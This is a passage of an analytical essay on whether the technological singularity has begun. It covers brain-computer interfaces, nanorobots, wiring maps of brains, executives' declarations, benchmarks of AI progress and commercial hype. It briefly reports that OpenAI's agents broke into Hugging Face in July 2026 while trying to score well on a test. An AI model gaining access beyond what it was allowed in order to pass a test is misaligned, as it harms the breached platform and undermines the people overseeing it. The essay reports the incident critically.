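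Advocates also say that people are already merging with machines. Kurzweil calls smartphones "brain extenders" in the interview with Fortune, but if owning a phone counts as merging, the forecast has already come true. In *The Conversation* he gives the example of Parkinson's patients with computers in their brains. Roughly one million people also have cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals for the hearing nerve. These devices are good evidence that the nervous system can tolerate electronics for decades and learn to use very sparse signals, since a cochlear implant replaces tens of thousands of nerve fibres with about 20 electrodes. But like the newer implants, they restore abilities that people have lost.

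The evidence is mixed on whether devices outside the head could make surgery unnecessary. The man with the speech implant also had an eye tracker, and he selected large buttons on a screen faster with the tracker (2.6 bits per second) than with the implant (1.7). With small buttons, the implant was much faster (2.9 against 0.8). Other devices worn outside the head do worse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that a headband that relies heavily on face and eye movements couldn't match a mouse. In 2025 Meta's researchers used a magnetic brain scanner to work out what volunteers were typing, but they got about a third of the characters wrong, and the scanner needs a shielded room.

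Meta had more success with a wristband that reads the signals going to the hand's muscles. It let people write about 21 words a minute. Non-invasive links may well be all people need to work closely with AI, which millions already do by typing, but they don't come close to giving anyone extra neocortex.

### From a thousand neurons to a million

Kurzweil's link would have to handle far more neurons than any current implant. A million is a useful first target because, as *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017) notes, the American government's BRAIN Initiative aimed to record that many at once in awake animals. Getting from a thousand to a million takes ten doublings.

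Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years over five decades. At that rate, ten doublings would take about 70 years. Most later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports a reanalysis by Stevenson, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) separates recordings made with electrodes from those made with light.

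| Estimate | Doubling time | Ten doublings | A million neurons, if 2026 starts at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7 years | 70 years | 2096 |
| Stevenson's reanalysis, 2021 | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 45 to 56 years | 2071 to 2082 |
| Stevenson's later update | 6 years | 60 years | 2086 |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, electrodes | 5.2 years | 52 years | 2078 |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, imaging | 1.6 years | 16 years | 2042 |
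| Rate needed for 2045 | 1.9 years | 19 years | 2045 |

The starting figure of 1,000 is on the high side for people, because Neuralink's implant has about that many electrodes and many of them may not work. Researchers have recorded far more neurons in animals. In 2021, a team at Rockefeller University used a microscope to record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex.

So Kurzweil could say that the fast row is the relevant one. But the microscope works only because the mouse's neurons make a protein that glows when they are active and researchers replaced part of its skull with glass. It images only the upper part of the cortex, and it measured each of the million neurons only about twice a second. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things.

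*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) compares the methods by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of useful measurements per second, which it caps at 200. A million neurons measured twice a second score the same as 10,000 neurons measured 200 times a second. A whole human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would score more than eight million times higher if measured 200 times a second.

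Going from a million neurons to all 86 billion would take another sixteen doublings, which would add about 26 years at the imaging rate or 85 at the electrode rate. According to *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), researchers have recorded every neuron at once only in small, transparent animals such as worms and young zebrafish. Kurzweil's merger might not need every neuron, and 256 electrodes were enough for fluent speech. But extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that each doubling of the number of recorded neurons improves models' predictions of brain activity by about the same amount, so recording about a thousand times as many neurons (ten doublings) would bring about ten equal improvements.

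These figures are hard to reconcile with the law of accelerating returns. Neural recording has benefited directly from smaller and cheaper chips, yet the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once doubles only every five to seven years, while the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two. Cheaper computing speeds up only the parts of the work that depend on computing.

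AI might make up the difference. To reach a million by 2045, progress with electrodes would have to be nearly three times as fast as the 5.2-year estimate, which isn't an outlandish demand. AI already does the decoding, and it can use what it learns from one person to help another. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which Neuralink trained a model on one participant, adjusted about 1 percent of it for a second, and got better results than with the second person's existing decoder. But surgeons still have to put the electrodes in, brains still have to heal, and researchers still have to wait to see how long implants last, as they did for the 19 months that the speech implant has been shown to work.

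### Robots in the bloodstream

Kurzweil wants to avoid surgery altogether. Kathleen Miles reports that he expects robots made from DNA strands to swim through the brain's capillaries, its smallest blood vessels, and let people back up their memories. Each robot would have to fit through a vessel less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide, get power, detect nearby neurons through the vessel wall and send the data out through the skull. It would also have to avoid causing clots or an immune reaction.

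Researchers have done some of these things separately, mostly in animals. In 2018 Chinese and American scientists injected mice with tiny tubes of folded DNA. The tubes opened on contact with a protein found on tumour blood vessels and released a drug that clotted the tumour's blood supply. They can respond to one chemical, but they have no computer or radio. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich used magnets to steer a drug capsule a millimetre or two wide through pigs' blood vessels and the fluid around a sheep's brain.

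The work closest to Kurzweil's idea came from Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT in November 2025. The researchers attached electronic devices about the size of a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices from the bloodstream to an inflamed part of the brain, so no brain surgery was needed. Near-infrared light from outside the head then powered the devices, which stimulated nearby neurons. But the researchers had caused the inflammation themselves to attract the cells, and the devices didn't record or transmit anything.

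Robots that can compute are still much too big. In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described one that senses temperature, runs a simple program and swims. It measures 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, so its longest side is about 40 times the width of a red blood cell. Making enough of them may not be a problem, since the engineers say they could cost a penny each, or ten million dollars for a billion. Power is a harder problem, because each robot runs on about 75 billionths of a watt of light, and a billion of them would release 75 watts inside a brain that itself runs on about 20.

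The technology that has worked in people is much simpler. Billions have received COVID-19 vaccines that use fatty particles about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide to carry RNA into cells. The particles have no motor, sensor or computer, and they go where the blood and the body's chemistry take them.

In a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book for Diplomatic Courier, Joshua Huminski complains that Kurzweil cites Neuralink as evidence of progress, then jumps to nanobots and "skips the entire middle bit". Experiments since then have narrowed that gap slightly, but the criticism still seems fair for a technology Kurzweil expects in the 2030s.

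An older argument is about whether such machines are physically possible. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects by putting individual molecules in place. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley replied in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit around the atoms they handled and too sticky to release them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules without them. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley said that enzymes work in water and can't make most of what Drexler wanted. Kurzweil took Drexler's side in his 2005 book.

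Drexler's reply answered Smalley's objection about fingers, but living cells show only that biological assemblers are possible. More than twenty years later, nobody has built a dry, general-purpose assembler. The dispute matters less for brain robots than it once seemed to, because the MIT and Pennsylvania teams made their devices with chip-industry methods.

The physicist Richard Jones has a better objection. He accepts that nanoscale machines are possible, but argues that they will have to look more like biology than like shrunken engineering. At that scale, water is as thick as treacle, surfaces stick together, and molecules knock everything about. In one second, a ball 100 nanometres wide in warm water drifts about 60 times its own width, so rigid gears and arms that small would have trouble staying in position. A ball the size of a blood cell drifts only about a tenth of its width in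 the same time. Jones's argument is therefore strong against tiny mechanical parts but much weaker against a blood-cell-sized robot built some other way, though its designers would still have to deal with stickiness and power.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Copying a mind would require far more detail about the brain than any implant provides. The best maps of brain wiring come from dead animals. Researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each one with an electron microscope and use AI to trace every branch from slice to slice. In 2024 the international FlyWire project published a map of the complete brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Another project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 2025, which has about 84,000 neurons but ten times as many connections as the fly brain.

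A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and a million times as many as the piece of mouse cortex. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex from 1.4 million gigabytes of images. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times that volume.

The first complete wiring map of a nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons, appeared in 1986. The fly map came 38 years later, after the number of neurons mapped had doubled almost nine times. Mapping a human brain would take nineteen more doublings, which at the same pace would happen around 2107. Two data points are a very poor basis for a trend, and advocates have a good case that AI will speed up the work. People spent about 33 person-years correcting the AI's mistakes in the fly map. At that rate a human brain would need 20 million person-years, but a more accurate AI could remove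 most of that work.

Even a perfect wiring map wouldn't show how the brain works. It records which neurons connect, and the size of a connection gives some idea of its strength. It mostly leaves out the molecular channels that shape each neuron's signals, the chemicals that spread through the brain and change how whole regions behave, and the rules by which connections change with experience. Forty years after the worm's map appeared, no simulation reproduces everything the animal does. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched how the signals spread. Predictions from the wiring map were often wrong, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that travel outside the mapped connections.

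Work on the fly has been more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated its whole brain using the wiring map, the type of chemical each neuron releases and the same simple formula for every neuron. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons help the fly start feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system and filled in the missing settings by training it to detect movement. Many of its artificial neurons then behaved like the real ones.

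These results suggest that a useful simulation can leave out much of the molecular detail. Copying a particular person is harder, because the missing settings probably include much of what makes one person's memories different from another's. Training can give a network the ability to detect movement, but it can't recover what someone did on their tenth birthday. Jones argues that the brain's basic unit of computing is the molecule rather than the neuron, and he doubts that anyone alive today will be uploaded. If he is right about the molecules, copying a person would take much more than a complete wiring map of their brain.

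In Kurzweil's version, robots would also have to collect all this from a living brain without damaging it. Every wiring map so far has required a dead brain. Recording activity doesn't solve the problem either. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) discusses molecules that would log a neuron's activity on a strand, like a ticker tape. Researchers have since made protein chains that do something similar in mice, but they have to remove the brain to read the chains.

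## Measurements of current AI and the claim that the singularity has begun

Since 2025, the heads of several AI companies have said that the singularity is beginning or has already begun, although brain implants have not merged anyone with a machine in Kurzweil's sense. Researchers can check such claims in ways that Good and Vinge could not, by timing the tasks that AI systems complete, combining many tests into a single score, and estimating how much of an AI company's research its own models do. Working out what the executives meant is harder than making these measurements.

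### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

On 23 February 2025, Elon Musk declared, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June, Altman made a stronger claim in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman presents the two claims together, and gives the date of Musk's, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

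Altman described a mild singularity. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but granted that no system was updating its own code entirely by itself. Fortune (2025) placed him among those who expect a slow "takeoff", the term in AI circles for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. He had made a similar claim in 2017, when he said that "the merge" of people with machines had already started. Hudson (2017) disputed this.

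In January 2026 Musk said on Peter Diamandis's podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", and LaPresse (2026) quotes him calling it "a point of no return". Fortune (2026) reports that at the end of the month he more modestly described Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to one another, as "just the very early stages of the singularity".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He chose the line deliberately, and when asked about it afterwards, he said that the singularity, as he interprets the word, "means the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*).

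Altman made his plainest statement on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026: "We are now, like, in the singularity." Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" at about the same time.

Journalists interpreted Altman's remark differently. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described a threshold at which AI surpasses humans. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defined it as the point where people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. One of these could be true without the others. For example, an AI system might outperform every scientist and still be unable to build a better AI.

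### Marcus's ten tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of generative AI, complained that none of the executives had defined the term (Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*). That is slightly too strong, since Musk and Hassabis had both offered definitions of a sort. Hassabis's can't be false, because people are always in some era. But Musk's "point of no return" is a claim about the world, and Marcus rejects it because he says people could still switch the systems off. He says greed is the main reason they don't.

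Marcus also argues that a singularity should bring AI that can do anything an expert can, and much more. To show how far away that is, he uses ten tasks from a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms.

An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks: following the plot of a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two others, writing persuasive legal briefs without imaginary cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require an expert. The last four would be difficult for even the most capable people. AI would have to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no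 human involvement, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins the bet if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each. The loser gives money to charity, $20,000 if it is Brundage and $2,000 if it is Marcus. In July 2026 Marcus counted at most two tasks that AI could do.

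The bet is demanding. A system that did everything except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries would complete seven tasks, too few to win the bet, although most people would probably call it AGI. A reader pointed out under the original post that those three tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

Marcus's count may also need revising. Klainerman reports that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September and released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts on 6 October. Many of the October manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The last task therefore seems within reach, although the bet requires success on all twenty papers, which must come from different fields.

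The judges must decide whether any of this counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery, since the bet also says "paradigm-shifting". Klainerman thinks that even correct proofs of famous conjectures might not qualify. He gives the example of Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory that transformed algebra, and mathematicians have mostly forgotten Abel's original proof. On this view, AI could solve one problem after another without ever producing a theory that transforms a field, as Galois did.

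The tasks are a reasonable test of whether AI surpasses people across the board, and by that test it doesn't. But they are a poor test of Good's intelligence explosion, because AI doesn't need to write a good screenplay to speed up AI research. Even an AI that passed all ten might not cause an explosion, since research problems could get harder faster than it improves.

### Fixed weights and the laboratory loop

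Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, directly criticize the idea of self-improvement (Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*). Once a company has deployed a model, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, so the model does not learn while in use.

Other evidence supports the view that today's AI is bad at learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game, in which AI systems struggled to learn from experience. Nick Bostrom, who sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, compares a current model to a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day at work.

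But Good required a machine to design a better machine, not to change itself, and a model with fixed weights can help with that. One model writes code and runs experiments, the laboratory uses the results to train a second model, and the second model helps to build a third. Each model can be better than the last even though its weights don't change after training. So Riemer and Peter's argument rules out a chatbot that becomes more intelligent while people talk to it, but not the process Good described.

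Fixed weights limit how fast the self-improvement loop can run. A model gains no lasting skill from its discoveries during a research project until somebody trains a successor, which can take months. This keeps each round of improvement long, whereas a singularity in Ord's models needs rounds that shrink towards zero. With today's methods, runaway improvement over a weekend therefore looks very unlikely, though a large acceleration over several years does not.

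Other critics accept that AI can improve parts of itself but deny that the process sustains itself. Klainerman mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has proposed better algorithms for training the language model it runs on. He compares such results with seventy years of attempts to make life from simple chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the components, but reactions that work in isolation may fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has assembled a cell.

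Klainerman's comparison between chemists and AI companies seems flawed because their starting points differ. Chemists are trying to create a working system from separate parts, whereas AI companies already have one, made of people and machines, that produces a better model every few months. The companies can hand jobs from people to machines one at a time and keep whatever works. Klainerman's other argument is stronger. Current AI optimises whatever target people supply, and he asks what numerical target could have led anyone to calculus or the theory of evolution. If AI research needs new concepts of that kind, people may have to keep providing them.

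Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, replies that AI research rarely needs ideas on the scale of the transformer. Such ideas come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. This is plausible for the past few years, but Anthropic admits that today's methods may not produce good judgement about which problems to work on. It also says that it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, which may never happen.

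An older criticism holds up less well. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. That was fair with respect to sustained, autonomous self-improvement. But he also used two graphs to argue that no acceleration had begun, and neither graph can support that claim.

For the first graph, El Louadi used a published formula to convert growth in training compute into predicted improvements. This method has to produce a smooth line, regardless of how AI systems actually performed. The second graph shows annual gains on a multiple-choice test called MMLU falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100 percent and the best models were already near 90, so their gains would have shrunk even if progress had been speeding up.

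### Longer tasks and higher scores

The time horizon avoids that problem, at least for a while, because tasks can always get longer. METR, which tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the system works, and it doesn't mean that anyone can rely on the system for a 12-hour job.

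Using METR's measure, Anthropic reports horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It says the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four.

Hyperbolic growth would produce a shrinking doubling time, but so could a single improvement in method, such as the switch in 2024 to training models to reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's three figures don't show a steady acceleration, since the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year but only eightfold in the second. METR's revised table of January 2026 puts Sonnet 3.7 at 60 minutes instead of 90. If the other two figures stand, growth was 15-fold in the first year and 12-fold in the second, which would mean that much of the apparent slowdown comes from one uncertain measurement.

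METR also ran out of difficult tasks. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, testers need many tasks that it usually fails. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Steady doubling and runaway growth would differ most at the longest horizons, which METR can't reliably measure. By the time Altman said that the singularity had arrived, the best-known measure of AI progress could no longer be used to test his claim.

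Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of different difficulty, which leaves more room for scores to rise. Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then the pace has been steady, at about 14 or 15 points a year.

Some observers thought the trend was about to change again. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that Mythos Preview marked the start of faster progress. An unusually large model could also have caused such a jump in scores, and later results fit that explanation better. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the existing trend.

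However, a straight line on the index doesn't prove that progress is ordinary, because the size of a point depends on how Epoch builds the scale. The same improvement might look exponential on another scale, as Ord's chess example showed. Still, the declarations of 2026 didn't coincide with any clear break in the index's trend.

### How much of the research Claude does

Outsiders can't tell from test scores whether AI itself is causing the progress. They depend on AI companies' own records for that, and Anthropic has published the most.

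| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later | How it judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote, as a share of code added to the company's codebase | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Company records |
| Speedup of a program that trains a small model | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 | Timed runs |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | A Claude model |
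| Claude's next research step beats the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 model | 64%, April 2026 model | A Claude model |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | A Claude model |

The increases are large, but each measure has a weakness. Anthropic says its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that code, the other 20 percent would still be 1.6 times the 2024 daily total. It seems unlikely that engineers with such a capable assistant are typing more code than before. Either lines of code have become easier to produce, or the records omit some of Claude's work.

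The 52-fold speedup is the most objective result, since it is measured by running time. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But Anthropic supplied the goal and the test, and the program trains only a small model. The code behind Anthropic's largest models has presumably had far more expert attention and has much less waste to remove.

The comparison of next steps does not show that Claude has better scientific judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what it would have done. A club chess player shown only a grandmaster's blunders would often find a better move without being the stronger player. Anthropic gave every model the same 129 moments, so the rise from 51 to 64 percent is still some evidence that the models are getting better.

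The 26 percent figure attracted the most attention. It comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

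By the same ratings, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it with full autonomy. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

A Claude model might overrate or underrate Claude's contribution, and outsiders cannot tell. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which might eventually help. The list of tasks may also exaggerate the change. Anthropic says its staff now use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, so a list from July probably includes tasks that exist because Claude is good at them.

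Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it does not determine how much faster research goes. If those tasks once took 26 percent of the staff's time and now take none, and nothing else changed, research would take 74 percent as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other tasks would increase the gain, but it could be smaller if researchers spent the saved hours waiting for chips to run their experiments.

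### From faster work to faster progress

In a March 2026 poll, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic, which has published the most detailed evidence of any company, reported that it had so far found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible, because a person can write four times as much code or run four times as many analyses without making discoveries four times as often. Anyone who claims that an intelligence explosion has begun needs to show faster discovery.

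Such polls are also unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. The assessment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had done so well on most of the autonomy tests. METR had good reason to worry about relying on a survey. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR also warned Anthropic that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, so research could be moving faster than normal even without full automation.

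Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter test, in which acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress speeds up because of AI alone, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. AI companies have been adding both rapidly, and the scores would look much the same whether progress doubled because of AI or because a company doubled its spending on chips. On their estimates, described earlier, AI's feedback into its own research is still too weak to pass this test.

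In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment had a clear score, the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best performance that a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

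Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a task closer to ordinary research. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 attempt whole projects based on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents managed all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and authors may judge a machine's attempt at their own project harshly. Still, the results fit a pattern in which AI can do extremely well when it has a score to raise, but much worse when it has to decide what is worth finding out.

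### Software outside the laboratories

Other programmers show a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads.

Those numbers are consistent if writing code is only part of the work of releasing a program. Suppose it is 36 percent of the work. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, releases rise by 30 percent. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and checking other people's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into the same limit, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. The Next Web also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5 percent of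 all public changes to code on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. That is a large share for one product, but far below the share inside Anthropic.

The lack of extra downloads is harder to dismiss. Perhaps people already have most of the software they want, or the additional programs aren't very good. Either way, the study is a reason not to treat more code as more progress.

Marcus also describes a "Klarna effect", named after the Swedish payments company, in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. This is good evidence that some executives exaggerated, but weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, which would start in AI laboratories. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) argues that even very rapid progress in those laboratories could take much longer to change daily life, because companies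 have to reorganise and workers have to learn when to trust the systems.

### Testing each meaning

If "singularity" means that AI helps to build better AI, it has arrived, but that definition is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies feed back into their own development, and that AI has long done so.

Good's explosion is a much stronger claim, and the evidence up to October 2026 doesn't support it. No existing system far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and people still choose the research goals and check the results. Growth in the index scores hasn't sped up since 2024, and Anthropic hasn't seen a sustained doubling of its pace. Musk's "very early stages" could still be right, because the beginning of a hyperbolic curve looks like ordinary exponential growth, but for the same reason the data don't support his claim. Better evidence would come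 from a company whose progress kept accelerating while its staff and computing power stayed the same.

Some critics set more conditions for a singularity than Good did. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. Good's argument requires neither, because machines could go on designing better machines while people set their goals and kept them running. Jackson was responding to the incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk's supporters and critics both cite the incident, but the agents were trying to do well on a test, not to design a better AI.

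Vinge's horizon, past which prediction fails, doesn't seem to have arrived either. The best evidence is Altman's 2025 essay, which makes many predictions, including AI with novel insights in 2026, useful robots in 2027 and abundant energy in the 2030s. The first looks correct, given the mathematical results of 2026. Someone who can forecast the next decade in that much detail either isn't past Vinge's horizon or doesn't believe in one. Experts have been badly wrong about when AI would solve hard mathematical problems, but forecasters have long misjudged dates.

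Altman also wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Kelly gives a similar reason for thinking that the singularity will always seem near. By that argument, Altman had no more reason to announce the event horizon in 2025 than anyone would have had in 1800. To answer Kelly, Altman has to say what changed, and the obvious candidate is AI's contribution to its own development. His claim would then depend on Good's intelligence explosion, which the measurements don't yet show.

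Bostrom suggests that nobody might notice crossing into the singularity. He told Business Insider that someone who falls into a large black hole passes the event horizon without feeling anything, even though they can never return. If he is right, Altman and Musk couldn't have noticed the crossing either, and in this sense their declarations are untestable for now.

The claim is easiest to assess if the singularity means a merger of humans and machines. No implant has made a healthy person more intelligent, and Altman only imagined that high-capacity brain-computer interfaces might arrive around 2035, when some people would "plug in".

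Marcus calls Hassabis's "foothills" the safer choice of word, and it does postpone the harder claim. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis told an audience at Stanford in June that people would recognise the foothills in ten years' time. Unlike his definition of the singularity as the present era, that prediction could prove wrong, as it would if AI's progress levelled off well before 2036.

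## Business records and the charge of commercial hype

The heads of AI companies who announced the singularity in 2025 and 2026 were also asking investors for enormous sums. Long before them, Kurzweil sold speeches, courses and vitamin pills alongside his forecasts. Critics who call the predictions hype, meaning promotion that goes beyond the evidence, usually argue that advocates profit when other people believe in a singularity and that this profit shapes what they say. Business records can often establish the profit, but they rarely show how it affected anyone's judgement.

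### Deception, bias and selection

The harshest version of the charge is that advocates don't believe what they say. A critic would need evidence of private beliefs to prove this, such as an email in which an executive dismisses the forecast he gave on stage, or a long-term budget based on the assumption that AI will stall. High prices and failed predictions aren't enough, because sincere advocates could have both.

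A milder version of the charge is that advocates are sincere but biased by money. If so, they should err in the profitable direction, and by more than well-informed people with nothing to gain. Kurzweil marked 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 correct, while one group of volunteers accepted 42 percent as correct. That gap fits the charge, but pride could also explain it. The early dates AGI researchers give for the arrival of AGI fit it too, but these researchers may have entered the field because they already expected AGI soon.

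Another possibility is that no individual is dishonest or biased, and audiences and investors simply pay most for the boldest speakers. If 101 honest forecasters gave dates for the singularity from 2030 to 2130, one for each year, the middle date would be 2080. But if a conference invited the five with the earliest dates, its audience would hear only dates from 2030 to 2034 and get a misleading picture of what forecasters think. A critic who blames this selection has to show that bold forecasters earn more than cautious ones with equally good records.

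### Singularity University

Singularity University is the clearest case of a business built on the idea of the singularity. Kurzweil and Diamandis founded it with help from Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, as Horgan noted in his 2010 Scientific American column. The table compares its prices over the years.

| Source | Course | Price | Price per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Spectrum, 2010 | Nine days, for executives | $15,000 | $1,667 |
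| IEEE Spectrum, 2010 | Ten weeks, for graduates | $25,000 | $357 |
| MIT Technology Review, later | One week, for executives | $14,000 | $2,000 |
| Singularity, for 2027 | Five days, for executives | $15,900 | $3,180 |

American consumer prices have risen by about half since 2010, so the executive course now costs roughly a quarter more per day in real terms. But high fees are normal in executive education. TechSpot's *Business schools are charging $28,000 to teach executives* describes courses for future "chief AI officers" at established institutions, including the University of Chicago's business school. Companies will evidently pay such fees for courses that include no claims about a singularity.

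Rennie made a better complaint in IEEE Spectrum, about the timing of Kurzweil's predictions. Kurzweil says he began studying technological trends because technology businesses often fail by releasing a product at the wrong time. His courses therefore sell advice about timing, which has been the weakest part of his forecasts. Rennie pointed out that anyone who relied on the 1990s predictions to launch a product that needed driverless cars or live speech translation could have been in trouble.

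Customers have defended the courses. Stela Mocan, an IT manager at the World Bank and formerly Moldova's chief information officer, told MIT Technology Review that the university, unlike governments, was willing to face the effects of technology. Socrates, a blogger who himself writes about the singularity, made one of the sharper attacks in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*. He argued that Khan Academy and Wikipedia educate people far more cheaply and "with much less hype". He thought the university had mainly succeeded at raising money, hiring people and promoting its legend.

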